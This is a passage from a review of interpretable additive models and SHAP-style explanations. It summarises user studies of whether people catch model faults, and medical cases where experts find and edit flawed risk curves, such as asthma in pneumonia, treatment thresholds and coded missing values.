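If exact curves are especially good for finding faults, people should notice errors in them that they miss in SHAP plots. Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared the two on census income data in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). They planted a common data error by replacing the ages of some people who earned more than $50,000 with 38, the average age. They took this error from an earlier study, in which 4 of 11 data scientists mentioned it while exploring a dataset with both tools.

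Chen and colleagues recruited 80 people online and divided them into four groups of 20. One group saw a GAM's contributions for 1,000 cases, plotted against the value of each feature. The second group saw SHAP values plotted the same way, the third saw LIME values, and the fourth saw only the model's predictions. After 15 practice questions with feedback, each person looked at plots from 15 more models and judged whether each model had a fault.

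| Plots | Correct answers, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The GAM and SHAP groups did significantly better than the other two, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.998). The groups were small, and the results are compatible with anything from a lead of about 17 points for SHAP to a lead of about 11 points for the GAM. The experiment therefore cannot show that the two are equally good, but it does not support the claim that only exact curves expose such a fault.

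The result makes sense for an error in a single feature, because SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model and should come close for a nearly additive one. However, the groups saw different models as well as different explanations. The SHAP software could not explain the GAM, so Chen and colleagues applied SHAP to LightGBM, an ensemble of boosted trees.

They also trained neural networks to answer the same questions from the same numbers. When the age error affected at least 20% of the high earners, these simulated users found it every time with either explanation. At 5%, their accuracy was 81% with SHAP and 59% with the GAM. A second fault, in which two columns carried the same information, produced a larger gap. As the overlap grew from 10% to 90%, accuracy rose from 75% to nearly 100% with SHAP and from 57% to 72% with the GAM. The GAM results varied widely between runs, with standard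 errors of about 25 points at the higher levels of overlap. Boosted trees and GAMs can divide weight between duplicate columns differently, so the gap may come from the models rather than the explanations.

Charts of single cases were much less useful. In another task, participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price, and had to say whether making it longer would raise the price. They were right 46% of the time with one item's GAM contributions and 41% with SHAP values, neither better than guessing. They reached 69% with LIME, which estimates a curve's slope instead of its height. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that SHAP explanations can be uninformative even for a GAM, if its curves are decision trees of unlimited depth.

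An error that involves two features would be a harder test. Suppose faulty records make the risk too low for young smokers and old non-smokers, and too high for old smokers and young non-smokers. If the four groups are equally large, the errors cancel out in the separate curves for age and smoking. An EBM can show the problem as a heat map if it includes this pair of features. A SHAP plot for age would show points scattered above and below the usual curve, and an analyst would have to think of colouring them by smoking to see why. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reports that interactions are everywhere in practical datasets, and proposes training a GAM to check whether SHAP explains a model adequately. Exact terms might have an advantage in detecting interaction errors, but Chen and colleagues did not plant such a fault.

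### Deciding that a feature is spurious

A perfect decomposition shows that a model uses a feature, but not whether it should. In Rudin's example, the word "portable" appears on chest X-rays taken with portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients who are too ill to move. The same contribution of +0.8 for "portable" would be spurious in a model meant to recognise lung disease, but could be legitimate in a model meant to predict death. Adebayo and colleagues accept that only domain expertise can settle whether a signal is spurious.

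In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a series of tests for this decision while studying why people prefer some texts to others. Channel tests look for information from outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. Path tests check whether a feature predicts the outcome only because it goes together with something else. The paper's example is horror prompts, which might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. The invented numbers below show how a path test works.

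| Stories | First person: upvoted | Not first person: upvoted |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Other genres | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 54 of 100 (54%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

First-person stories do better by 18 percentage points overall, but there is no difference within each genre. If a horror prompt leads writers to use the first person, the first person has no effect of its own and is a spurious feature. But writing in the first person may instead make a story more frightening, so that readers count it as horror and like it for that reason. The first person would then be a real cause of the upvotes, and comparing stories within a genre would wrongly remove its effect. The table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how people write and read stories.

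The last step is explicitly a judgement. Spangher and colleagues ask a language model whether the feature measures how an item was collected, selected or presented, rather than the quality of the work. They tested the procedure with planted artefacts, including a footnote mark on 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the others, and it found them all. A footnote mark clearly has no bearing on how funny a joke is, but features such as length or genre are harder to judge. They also point out that controlling for such features changes what the model predicts. If it compares only stories of the same length and genre, it no longer predicts what readers prefer overall.

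An experiment can show more than a table can if someone has decided beforehand what should affect the score. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train or compare language models. They gave it pairs of short programs, one correct and one faulty. It preferred the correct program 61.5% of the time when that program had the explanatory comments, but only 50.7% when the faulty one had them. Subtracting the part of the score that surface features could predict reduced this gap from 10.8 points to 3.7. They knew this was an improvement because running the programs had shown which were correct, and they had edited only the comments.

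Weon and Kang had no such guarantee on ordinary question-answering data. The subtraction improved agreement with human labels where surface features were misleading, but reduced it overall. An answer may repeat words from the question because it exploits a shortcut or because it is relevant, and they found that none of their statistics distinguished the two cases.

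## Experiments with people who use the models

To decide that a feature is spurious, a person must look at the model, notice something odd and act on it. Researchers have tested whether people do this using apartment prices, income data, hospital records and fraud cases. Exact terms helped people with some of the four oversight tasks and hindered them with others. People's opinions of an explanation poorly predicted how well they used it.

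### Predicting the model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest of these studies. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. The other 998 saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, but the researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether its coefficients were visible.

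After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw the model's prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The table shows average results for ten ordinary apartments, with dollar figures from the 2021 version of the paper. The average price was $1.2 million.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
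|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| None | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two coefficients were much better than the others at guessing the model's predictions (p < 0.001). The test statistic implies a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw eight coefficients did worst, behind even those who saw only examples of the hidden model's predictions. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, showed the same pattern.

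Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) reported a similar effect of length in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for a given input, and to say how its prediction would change if the input changed slightly. People were less accurate when the model took more operations to run. An exact sum therefore helps people predict a model's output unaided only if the sum is short.

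Predicting the model's output more accurately did not help participants estimate the price more accurately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Having any model reduced participants' error by about $90,000, and copying its predictions would have reduced it further.

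The third experiment, with 999 people in the analysis, measured how far people moved from their first estimates toward the model's prediction. If someone starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, they have moved halfway. Again there was no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.205). It also didn't matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

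### Noticing a large mistake

The linear model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had, so its prediction was far too high for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers thought people who could see the coefficients would be better at catching the mistake. In the first two experiments they were worse at it, staying closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not see the model's coefficients (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001). The test statistics imply effects of about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, which are fairly small.

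On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made larger errors than people without one. Those who saw the coefficients made the largest errors.

The fourth experiment tested a remedy, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Half of the 800 participants saw the warning, and all of them used the two-feature model. The table gives the average estimates for two apartments that the model overpriced.

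| Apartment (one bedroom, three bathrooms) | Warning | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, visible coefficients raised the average estimate by about $110,000 for both apartments. With the warning, both groups' estimates moved further from the model's prediction, and the remaining differences between the groups were not significant.

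Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout. The warning's success fits this explanation but does not prove it, because pointing out the problem would help with almost any kind of inattention. Two coefficients are also not much information to take in. Seeing $350,000 per bathroom may instead have given people a reason to accept the high price. The experiments did not record how participants reasoned, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

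The coefficients did help the researchers. They designed the odd apartments after seeing how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box. The difference may be due more to the task than to the display. The researchers were looking for a weakness in the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50.

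These results come from laypeople and one linear model. No group saw a post hoc explanation, so the experiments show the effect of revealing a model's terms but not whether exact terms work better than SHAP values.

### Data scientists with exact and approximate charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, compared additive models and post hoc explanations directly. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company explore census income data containing several planted problems. Six used an EBM with its own plots, and five used SHAP plots of a LightGBM model. The two models were about equally accurate.

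On average, each person noticed between two and three of the six problems. Ten people doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, but a question had asked them about exactly that. Eight recognised that explanations of 20 misclassified cases were not enough to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were in the data behind the plots, and people noticed them much less often:

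- Four noticed the false ages, the error that Chen and colleagues later planted in their own experiment.
- Three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education.
- Three questioned the arbitrary grouping of working hours into wide bands.
- One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

Participants made 11 of a possible 44 detections, with Kaur and colleagues counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as a detection. The participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One EBM user saw the false peak at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The plot had displayed the fault correctly, but the user took it for a fact about income.

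A group of 11 is too small to compare the tools, so Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and randomly assigned each person to EBM or SHAP charts. About half of each group saw scrambled charts, in which the names of the least important features appeared beside the largest bars.

The EBM group answered factual questions about the charts more accurately, felt more confident that they understood the charts and reported less mental effort. When the charts were scrambled, the EBM group was also less confident than the SHAP group that the underlying model was reasonable. These results favor the exact tool, but the two software packages' charts differed in design as well as mathematics, so exactness may not be what made the EBM's charts easier to read.

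The advantage did not extend to what people said or decided, which matters because an overseer's private doubts prevent no harm if the overseer still approves the model. Few in either group expressed suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and the groups did not differ in how ready they thought the model was for use. Only 18.3% of all respondents rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, although 97 of the 197 had seen scrambled charts.

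Many respondents also misunderstood the units. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart of a single case, and 1.9% could on a feature's curve or SHAP plot. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data, and an exact contribution in log-odds is of little use to someone who mistakes it for a probability.

Tan and colleagues argue that curves are more practical than explanations of single cases because examining enough cases to understand a model can take too much human effort. But the false peak at 38 was visible in a single plot, and most of the data scientists who looked at that plot raised no concern.

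### Overruling the model in a single case

To contest a decision, someone has to judge whether the model is right about one person or transaction. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied this in fraud detection and other risk assessments. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case they saw a risk score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and a short written explanation, and decided whether the case was a risk. The researchers varied how the Shapley values represented unknown features, and left out the explanation in some cases as a control.

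The table gives odds ratios for six of the eight variants. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation, and for clarity it means no difference from the average over all the explanations.

| How the variant fills in unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values drawn together from the dataset (interventional SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
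| Values drawn from the dataset one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that fit the known features (observational SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| The average of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Altered cases that lead to a chosen output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |

No variant significantly changed analysts' accuracy. Three of them clearly raised analysts' confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias.

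The accuracy estimates are imprecise, however. For the variant with the highest ratio, 1.19, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If an analyst is right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to being right between 77% and 87% of the time with one. The study therefore offers no evidence of a benefit, but it does not rule out a useful one. It measured confidence rather than how often explanations led analysts to accept a wrong score, so the automation bias is an inference.

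The size of the model's error had a much stronger effect on analysts' accuracy, and they were far more likely to decide wrongly when the score was further from the truth. They may have relied on the inaccurate scores, or the same cases may have been hard for both the analysts and the model.

The ratings also did not match the technical quality measures. In one common test of faithfulness, researchers remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and check how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The variant that replaces unknown features with zero did best on this test, but participants found it the most confusing, and it lengthened a typical review by 16%. Sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such measures are useful for debugging but cannot replace tests with users.

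Some of the cases used logistic regression, which is additive, and the others used LightGBM. The published comparison pools the two, so it does not show whether people reviewed the additive model's decisions better than LightGBM's.

A smaller study of doctors points to the same gap between approval and performance. In a thesis, Orlowska asked clinicians to judge predictions about whether COVID-19 patients should go home or stay in hospital, with either SHAP values or a decision tree as explanations. The clinicians rated SHAP as easier to understand and more helpful. They accepted 86% of the predictions, although only half were correct. Even if every prediction they rejected was wrong, they accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. SHAP did not prevent this over-reliance, but it may not have caused it, because the figures do not show how many predictions the clinicians would have accepted without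 an explanation.

### Agreeing on what to remove

An expert has to read an additive model's curves and decide which ones are wrong before deleting a faulty term. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested how well 12 doctors from a German university hospital could do both. They trained a GAM on American intensive-care records to predict death in hospital. The model had 34 curves and 34 heat maps for pairs of features, and the doctors reviewed four of each after a ten-minute introductory video. Half of the eight plots contradicted medical knowledge.

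The doctors judged whether statements were true, such as that a respiratory rate of 35 breaths per minute carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They judged about 83% of the 360 statements correctly, an average of about 25 out of 30 per doctor. Guessing would have given an average of 15, since the answers were yes or no. If we assume that the doctors either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about two thirds of the answers.

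The doctors typically rated their own understanding as "Certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues take these results as evidence that doctors can read such models correctly and with confidence. The results are encouraging given how short the introduction was, but an error rate of one in six is high for someone deciding whether a model is safe. Irregular shapes, weak effects, outlying values and bands of very different widths made the plots harder to interpret.

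The doctors also disagreed about which plots to exclude from the model. The researchers had expected this, because the question was very open to interpretation. A plot can look medically wrong because the model has a fault or because it reflects how the hospital treated its patients. Two doctors who read the plot equally well may disagree about which it is, so a hospital that plans to edit its model needs both readable curves and a way to settle such disagreements.

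Hegselmann and colleagues also make a good argument for checking the model before it is used. Doctors often have no time to verify an explanation for each patient, but they can review a transparent model's terms once and then use its predictions. This fits the apartment experiments, which suggest that visible terms are most useful to someone examining the model rather than handling a case. However, the review depends entirely on a few people noticing the fault, and they would have had to look at 68 plots for this model. The study had no group with SHAP plots, so it does not show whether doctors would have read those less well.

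### Why people fail to check

Information overload can explain some of these failures, but misplaced trust is at least as important. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted both tools partly because they were popular and publicly available. One SHAP user reasoned that such a tool "must be doing something right". Others used the plots to rationalize suspicious results. A readable chart may make this easier because it gives people details to use in their explanations.

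In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, and those who read the charts more accurately, rated the model as less ready for use. Kaur and colleagues had not planned these analyses, and the correlations with experience were weak. But even some very experienced participants relied on intuition and saw nothing wrong with scrambled charts.

Many participants also had little reason to look for faults, because their pay did not depend on catching errors and nobody would suffer if they missed one. Professional overseers have more at stake, but a queue of cases and a model that is usually right can also discourage them from checking. A specific warning can give people a reason to check. It worked for the unusual apartments, and in Adebayo and colleagues' study only people who had both a warning and concept-based explanations rejected the faulty dog classifier. However, someone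 must first suspect the problem, or an automatic check must flag it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but they did not test one.

Asking people for their own estimate first is easier to arrange. In the third apartment experiment, participants priced all 12 apartments before they saw the model. Visible coefficients then no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes (p = 0.847 for the apartment with three bathrooms), but did not make them better at it either. This is promising but not conclusive, because the experiment also had a shorter practice phase and did not ask people to guess the model's predictions.

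Other proposals would change how models are displayed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's terms until the user asks for them, and Kaur and colleagues recommend interactive tools that let people follow up on a doubt. Equally accurate GAMs can have very different-looking curves, so *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) proposes choosing among them to suit the individual user. This might make the curves easier to read, but a user could also prefer a smooth curve that hides a real fault. A test of any such design should therefore include planted errors and count how many of them people catch, as well as asking which version people prefer.

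## Medical models: faults found by inspection and repaired by editing

The best-known fault found by reading a model comes from pneumonia care. In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The project still chose logistic regression for real patients because of a rule in one of the less accurate models.

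### Asthma and the risk of death

That model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide admissions would send asthmatic patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

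The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They worried more about similar faults that nobody had thought of. For example, pregnant women might also receive unusually intensive care, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had the asthma fault too, but the researchers could see it and correct it by changing one weight.

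The researchers saw the fault in the readable models and only inferred that the networks had it too. But people sometimes retell this story as the failure of a black box, as Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an early form of the EBM to one of the datasets, which had 46 features and covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. The model had 56 terms, 10 of them pairwise, and an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two tree ensembles. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a developer could set its term to zero or redraw it. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more intensive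 care, but wanted to investigate before changing the terms.

A post hoc explanation might also have exposed the asthma fault. A SHAP dependence plot shows each patient as a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If a network gave asthma roughly the same effect as the additive models did, the dots for asthmatic patients would mostly lie below the others, and a doctor could notice. Nobody tested this at the time, since SHAP appeared only in 2017. The case therefore shows the advantage of a readable model only over a network with no explanation. It is stronger evidence that additive models are easier to repair, because a SHAP plot has no term to edit.

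Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. The model had more than 4,000 terms, so they examined only the six largest contributions for each of three patients.

### Jumps at treatment thresholds

Treatment can also distort the curve for a laboratory result. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 10% at a blood test value of 2 to 20% at a value of 4. Doctors treat everyone at 3 or above, which halves their risk. The observed risk then climbs to almost 15% just below 3, drops to 7.5% at 3 and reaches only 10% at 4. A model trained on these records will rank a patient at 4 as safer than one at 2.9, although the patient at 4 is sicker.

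In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in the pneumonia data and in three sets of intensive-care records that one hospital collected over three decades. The table lists some of their findings with EBMs.

| Feature | Records | Shape of the risk curve | Treatment at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
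| Creatinine (high when the kidneys fail) | Newest intensive-care set | Peaks at 3–5 mg/dL, then falls sharply | Continuous dialysis becomes much more common at 3 and again at 6 |
| Sodium | All three intensive-care sets | Falls above 150 mEq/L | More water and electrolyte replacement |
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Jumps as pressure drops below 80 mmHg | Not examined |
| Age | All three intensive-care sets | Jumps at 80; earlier jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have faded | Not examined |

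They also automated the search with two tests. The first checks whether a curve with a jump fits the data on deaths better than the same curve with a straight slope in place of the jump. The second flags places where a rising curve turns downwards. It doesn't flag dips, because the bottom of a dip is usually the healthy range.

The curves for creatinine and sodium match the treatment records, which supports the explanation but does not prove that treatment caused the drop in risk. Some jumps may also be artefacts of sparse data. In the 2015 pneumonia model, risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump by changing people's activity and health insurance. They could not tell whether the second occurred because doctors treat patients over 85 differently or because the model was wrong. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, tree-based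 GAMs produced a jump that did not exist, which is another reason to check treatment records before editing a curve.

When treatment really does lower patients' risk, a model that shows the drop is faulty only for some uses. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths under its current treatment needs the model to include the effect of dialysis. But if the hospital uses the same model to decide who gets dialysis, it could withhold treatment from the patients who need it most.

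A SHAP dependence plot would probably show these jumps if the black box were an ensemble of boosted trees, unless interactions scattered the dots too widely. Caruana and colleagues assumed that boosted trees contain similar jumps but did not check. Lengerich and colleagues warn that neural networks can miss jumps because they fit smoother functions. A faithful SHAP plot of such a network would show a smooth curve, which would not reveal the threshold to the overseer. Neither group compared its curves with SHAP plots.

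Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend partial dependence over SHAP for showing a feature's general relationship to risk. Partial dependence draws a single line, which would make a step easier to see, but the line can blend different patterns. In the pneumonia data, the curve for blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble, flattens abruptly at about 40 mg/dL for men but rises more gradually for women.

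### Missing values that look like measurements

In the pneumonia data, heart rate is listed as zero for 91% of patients. Hospital staff had apparently not recorded normal heart rates, and someone had coded the gaps as 0. Caruana and colleagues noticed this because the curve for heart rate looked odd. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) described how it affects the model's predictions in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*. No patient has a recorded rate between 38 and 125, so the model's curve is flat at +0.22 across that range, while a rate of zero contributes −0.04. If another hospital recorded every heart rate, the model would put the odds of death for a patient with a healthy pulse 30% higher than if the entry were blank.

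Chen and colleagues repaired the model by lowering the flat section to about the level at zero. This repair assumes that future patients with normal heart rates will resemble the patients whose heart rates nobody recorded.

A SHAP dependence plot would be empty for heart rates from 38 to 125, because each dot represents a real patient. A careful reader might notice the gap and discover the problem in the data, but would not see the +0.22 that the model would give a new patient in that range. A partial dependence plot would show it, because it is made by setting every patient's heart rate to each value in turn. Chen and colleagues expect most other kinds of model to have the same flaw, but they tried neither kind of plot.

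Filling gaps with the average caused a different problem in the intensive-care records. The P/F ratio measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood, and doctors often skip it when a patient seems to be breathing well. It was missing for 60% of patients, and someone had filled in the average, 323.6. The curve drops sharply at 323 because most patients recorded at that value were fairly healthy and nobody had measured their ratio. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 has impaired lungs but gets the same low score.

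No edit can fix this, because healthy and sick patients are at the same point on the curve. The developer has to give missing values their own code, such as −1, and retrain the model.

A SHAP plot would probably reveal this fault, because 60% of the dots would form a column at 323.6, mostly below their neighbours. In the closest test, the experiment with false ages planted at 38, people spotted the error about as often in SHAP plots as in GAM plots. Nobody has repeated the experiment with the P/F ratio.

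More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can make the fault harder to see. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate a missing value from the rest of the record. Both gave low P/F ratios to patients whose lungs were probably healthy, which lowered the predicted risk for really sick patients over a wide range of values. Since there was no single sharp dip to reveal the fault, they had to look at how the filled-in values were distributed. They also built an automatic detector for spikes at a feature's average, which flagged 4 of 13 features, including one whose spike they had missed by eye.

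Research teams that included Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, found all these faults. The faults are real, but the papers do not show how many others the teams missed, or how often a hospital's own staff would find one. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study overlooked most of the planted problems, which suggests that hospital staff might miss many faults too.

### Editing a curve

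Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets people edit a GAM without writing code. Working with a physician, they used it on the pneumonia model. The predicted risk dropped sharply for patients over 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. This could be chance, because few patients are that old, or people who live so long may be unusually robust. The physicians did not want to deny care to very old people on such weak evidence. The edit went as follows:

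1. The user loads the trained model and a sample of patients (here 5,000), and opens the curve for age.
2. The user selects the part of the curve to change and chooses an operation. The tool can drag the section up or down, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall steadily with as little change as possible, level it with either end, or set it to zero. The team levelled the section over 100 with the risk of slightly younger patients.
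3. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected section, or for a subgroup such as women. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. Of the 28 patients affected, two who survived now counted as predicted deaths.
4. The tool lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from everyone else. In this case, a disproportionate number were women.
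5. The user saves the edit with a note of the reason. Every edit is reversible, and the user has to confirm them all before exporting the model.

The team also set the asthma term to zero, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk. They called this edit conservative because asthma should arguably raise the score.

A second model, trained on the records of 26,564 children, predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Editing it required more judgement. Predicted risk should only have risen as breathing rate increased above normal, but the model's curve fluctuated. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a plateau typical of children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but rarely have sepsis. The team therefore chose the smallest change that made the curve rise steadily. They also raised the predicted risk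 for extremely low blood pressure, although most such readings were probably errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Wang and colleagues would favour the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm.

People who edit a model may disagree about what to change, as the doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study did. Wang and colleagues gave seven data scientists a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt scored lower than those with a little more. Five thought the pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the low scores anyway, one to make the relationship consistent and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. The participant who wanted consistency still worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they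 want". The tool records edits, so an auditor can see such changes, but it does not prevent them.

### Effects that remain after an edit

Deleting a term does not remove information that other features carry. Suppose early treatment lowers the log-odds of death by 0.4 for asthmatic patients, most of whom also have wheezing on record. Training might split this effect between the asthma and wheezing terms, at −0.2 each. If an expert sets the asthma term to zero, the wheezing term still lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.2 for a patient with both conditions. If the developer deletes the asthma column and retrains, the wheezing term may absorb nearly all of the −0.4. Editing the finished model at least leaves the other terms unchanged.

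Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured this kind of problem in their heart-attack screening models. They set a single decision threshold intended to find at least 85% of people who had had a heart attack. The EBM found a smaller share of these women than of these men, by an average of 12.8 percentage points over five splits of the data. XGBoost had almost the same gap.

They tried several remedies. Separate thresholds let the model flag women at a lower score than men. Reweighing gives some training cases more weight, so that sex and heart attacks are no longer associated in the weighted data, and then retrains the model. For the EBM, they also edited the sex term and every pairwise term that included sex. In the table, specificity is the share of people without a heart attack whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The last column compares how likely a flagged woman and a flagged man are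 to have had a heart attack.

| Model and remedy | Gap in detection | Specificity | Gap in the meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, no change | 0.128 | 0.679 | 0.038 |
| EBM, sex terms halved | 0.041 | 0.670 | 0.062 |
| EBM, sex terms deleted | 0.043 | 0.648 | 0.083 |
| EBM, sex terms deleted and an offset added for each sex | 0.010 | 0.664 | 0.070 |
| EBM, separate thresholds | 0.013 | 0.663 | 0.070 |
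| EBM, reweighing | 0.009 | 0.662 | 0.069 |
| XGBoost, no change | 0.127 | 0.679 | 0.038 |
| XGBoost, separate thresholds | 0.011 | 0.664 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost, reweighing | 0.012 | 0.661 | 0.069 |

Deleting the sex terms left a gap of 0.043, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that features correlated with sex account for most of the disparity. This is doubtful, because the deletion removed two thirds of the gap. It may even have reversed the gap, which the table would not show because it gives only the size of each gap. Halving the terms shrank the gap about as much as deleting them. Deletion also pushed the last two columns beyond the values they have when detection is nearly equal, as one would expect if the model now missed more men than women. Either way, the remaining gap comes from other features, since the edited model no longer uses sex.

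The successful edit depended on the offset. Adding a constant to every woman's log-odds has the same effect on decisions as lowering the threshold for women by that amount, so part of the EBM's repair is equivalent to setting separate thresholds for men and women, which any model can use. The three successful remedies performed about equally well, and the two that do not require an additive model also worked on XGBoost. Bin Tareaf and colleagues value the edit because it is reversible and leaves a machine-readable record, but a pair of thresholds is also easy to record and reverse.

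All three remedies lowered specificity by about 0.015, adding about 15 false alarms for every 1,000 people without a heart attack. They also made a flag weaker evidence of a past heart attack for women relative to men. Fewer women than men have had heart attacks, so when the model detects the same share of cases in each sex and raises false alarms at the same rate, a larger share of the women it flags are false alarms.

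Bin Tareaf and colleagues identified and excluded the audit's leaking features before they fitted any model, using their knowledge of what the survey questions meant. They might not have noticed the leakage from an EBM's curves, because a curve on which angina greatly increases the chance of a past heart attack looks medically correct.

### Checking an edited model

An edit needs its own validation, and the original test data are often unsuitable for it. In the pneumonia records, asthmatic patients did die less often. A model edited to predict a higher risk for them should therefore do worse on those records, even if it would lead to safer admission decisions. A drop in test accuracy can mean either that the edit is harmful or that it removed the intended pattern.

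Ideally, a hospital would collect data on patients who did not receive the special treatment, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care for this purpose is usually unethical. A hospital can still list the patients for whom the edit would change a decision, ask doctors who did not make the edit to review those cases, and follow the results after deployment. Wang and colleagues say that an edited model must be tested in its intended use, and they planned to monitor the sepsis model in a large hospital. None of these papers reports whether an edited model improved patients' outcomes.

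### Scores at the bedside

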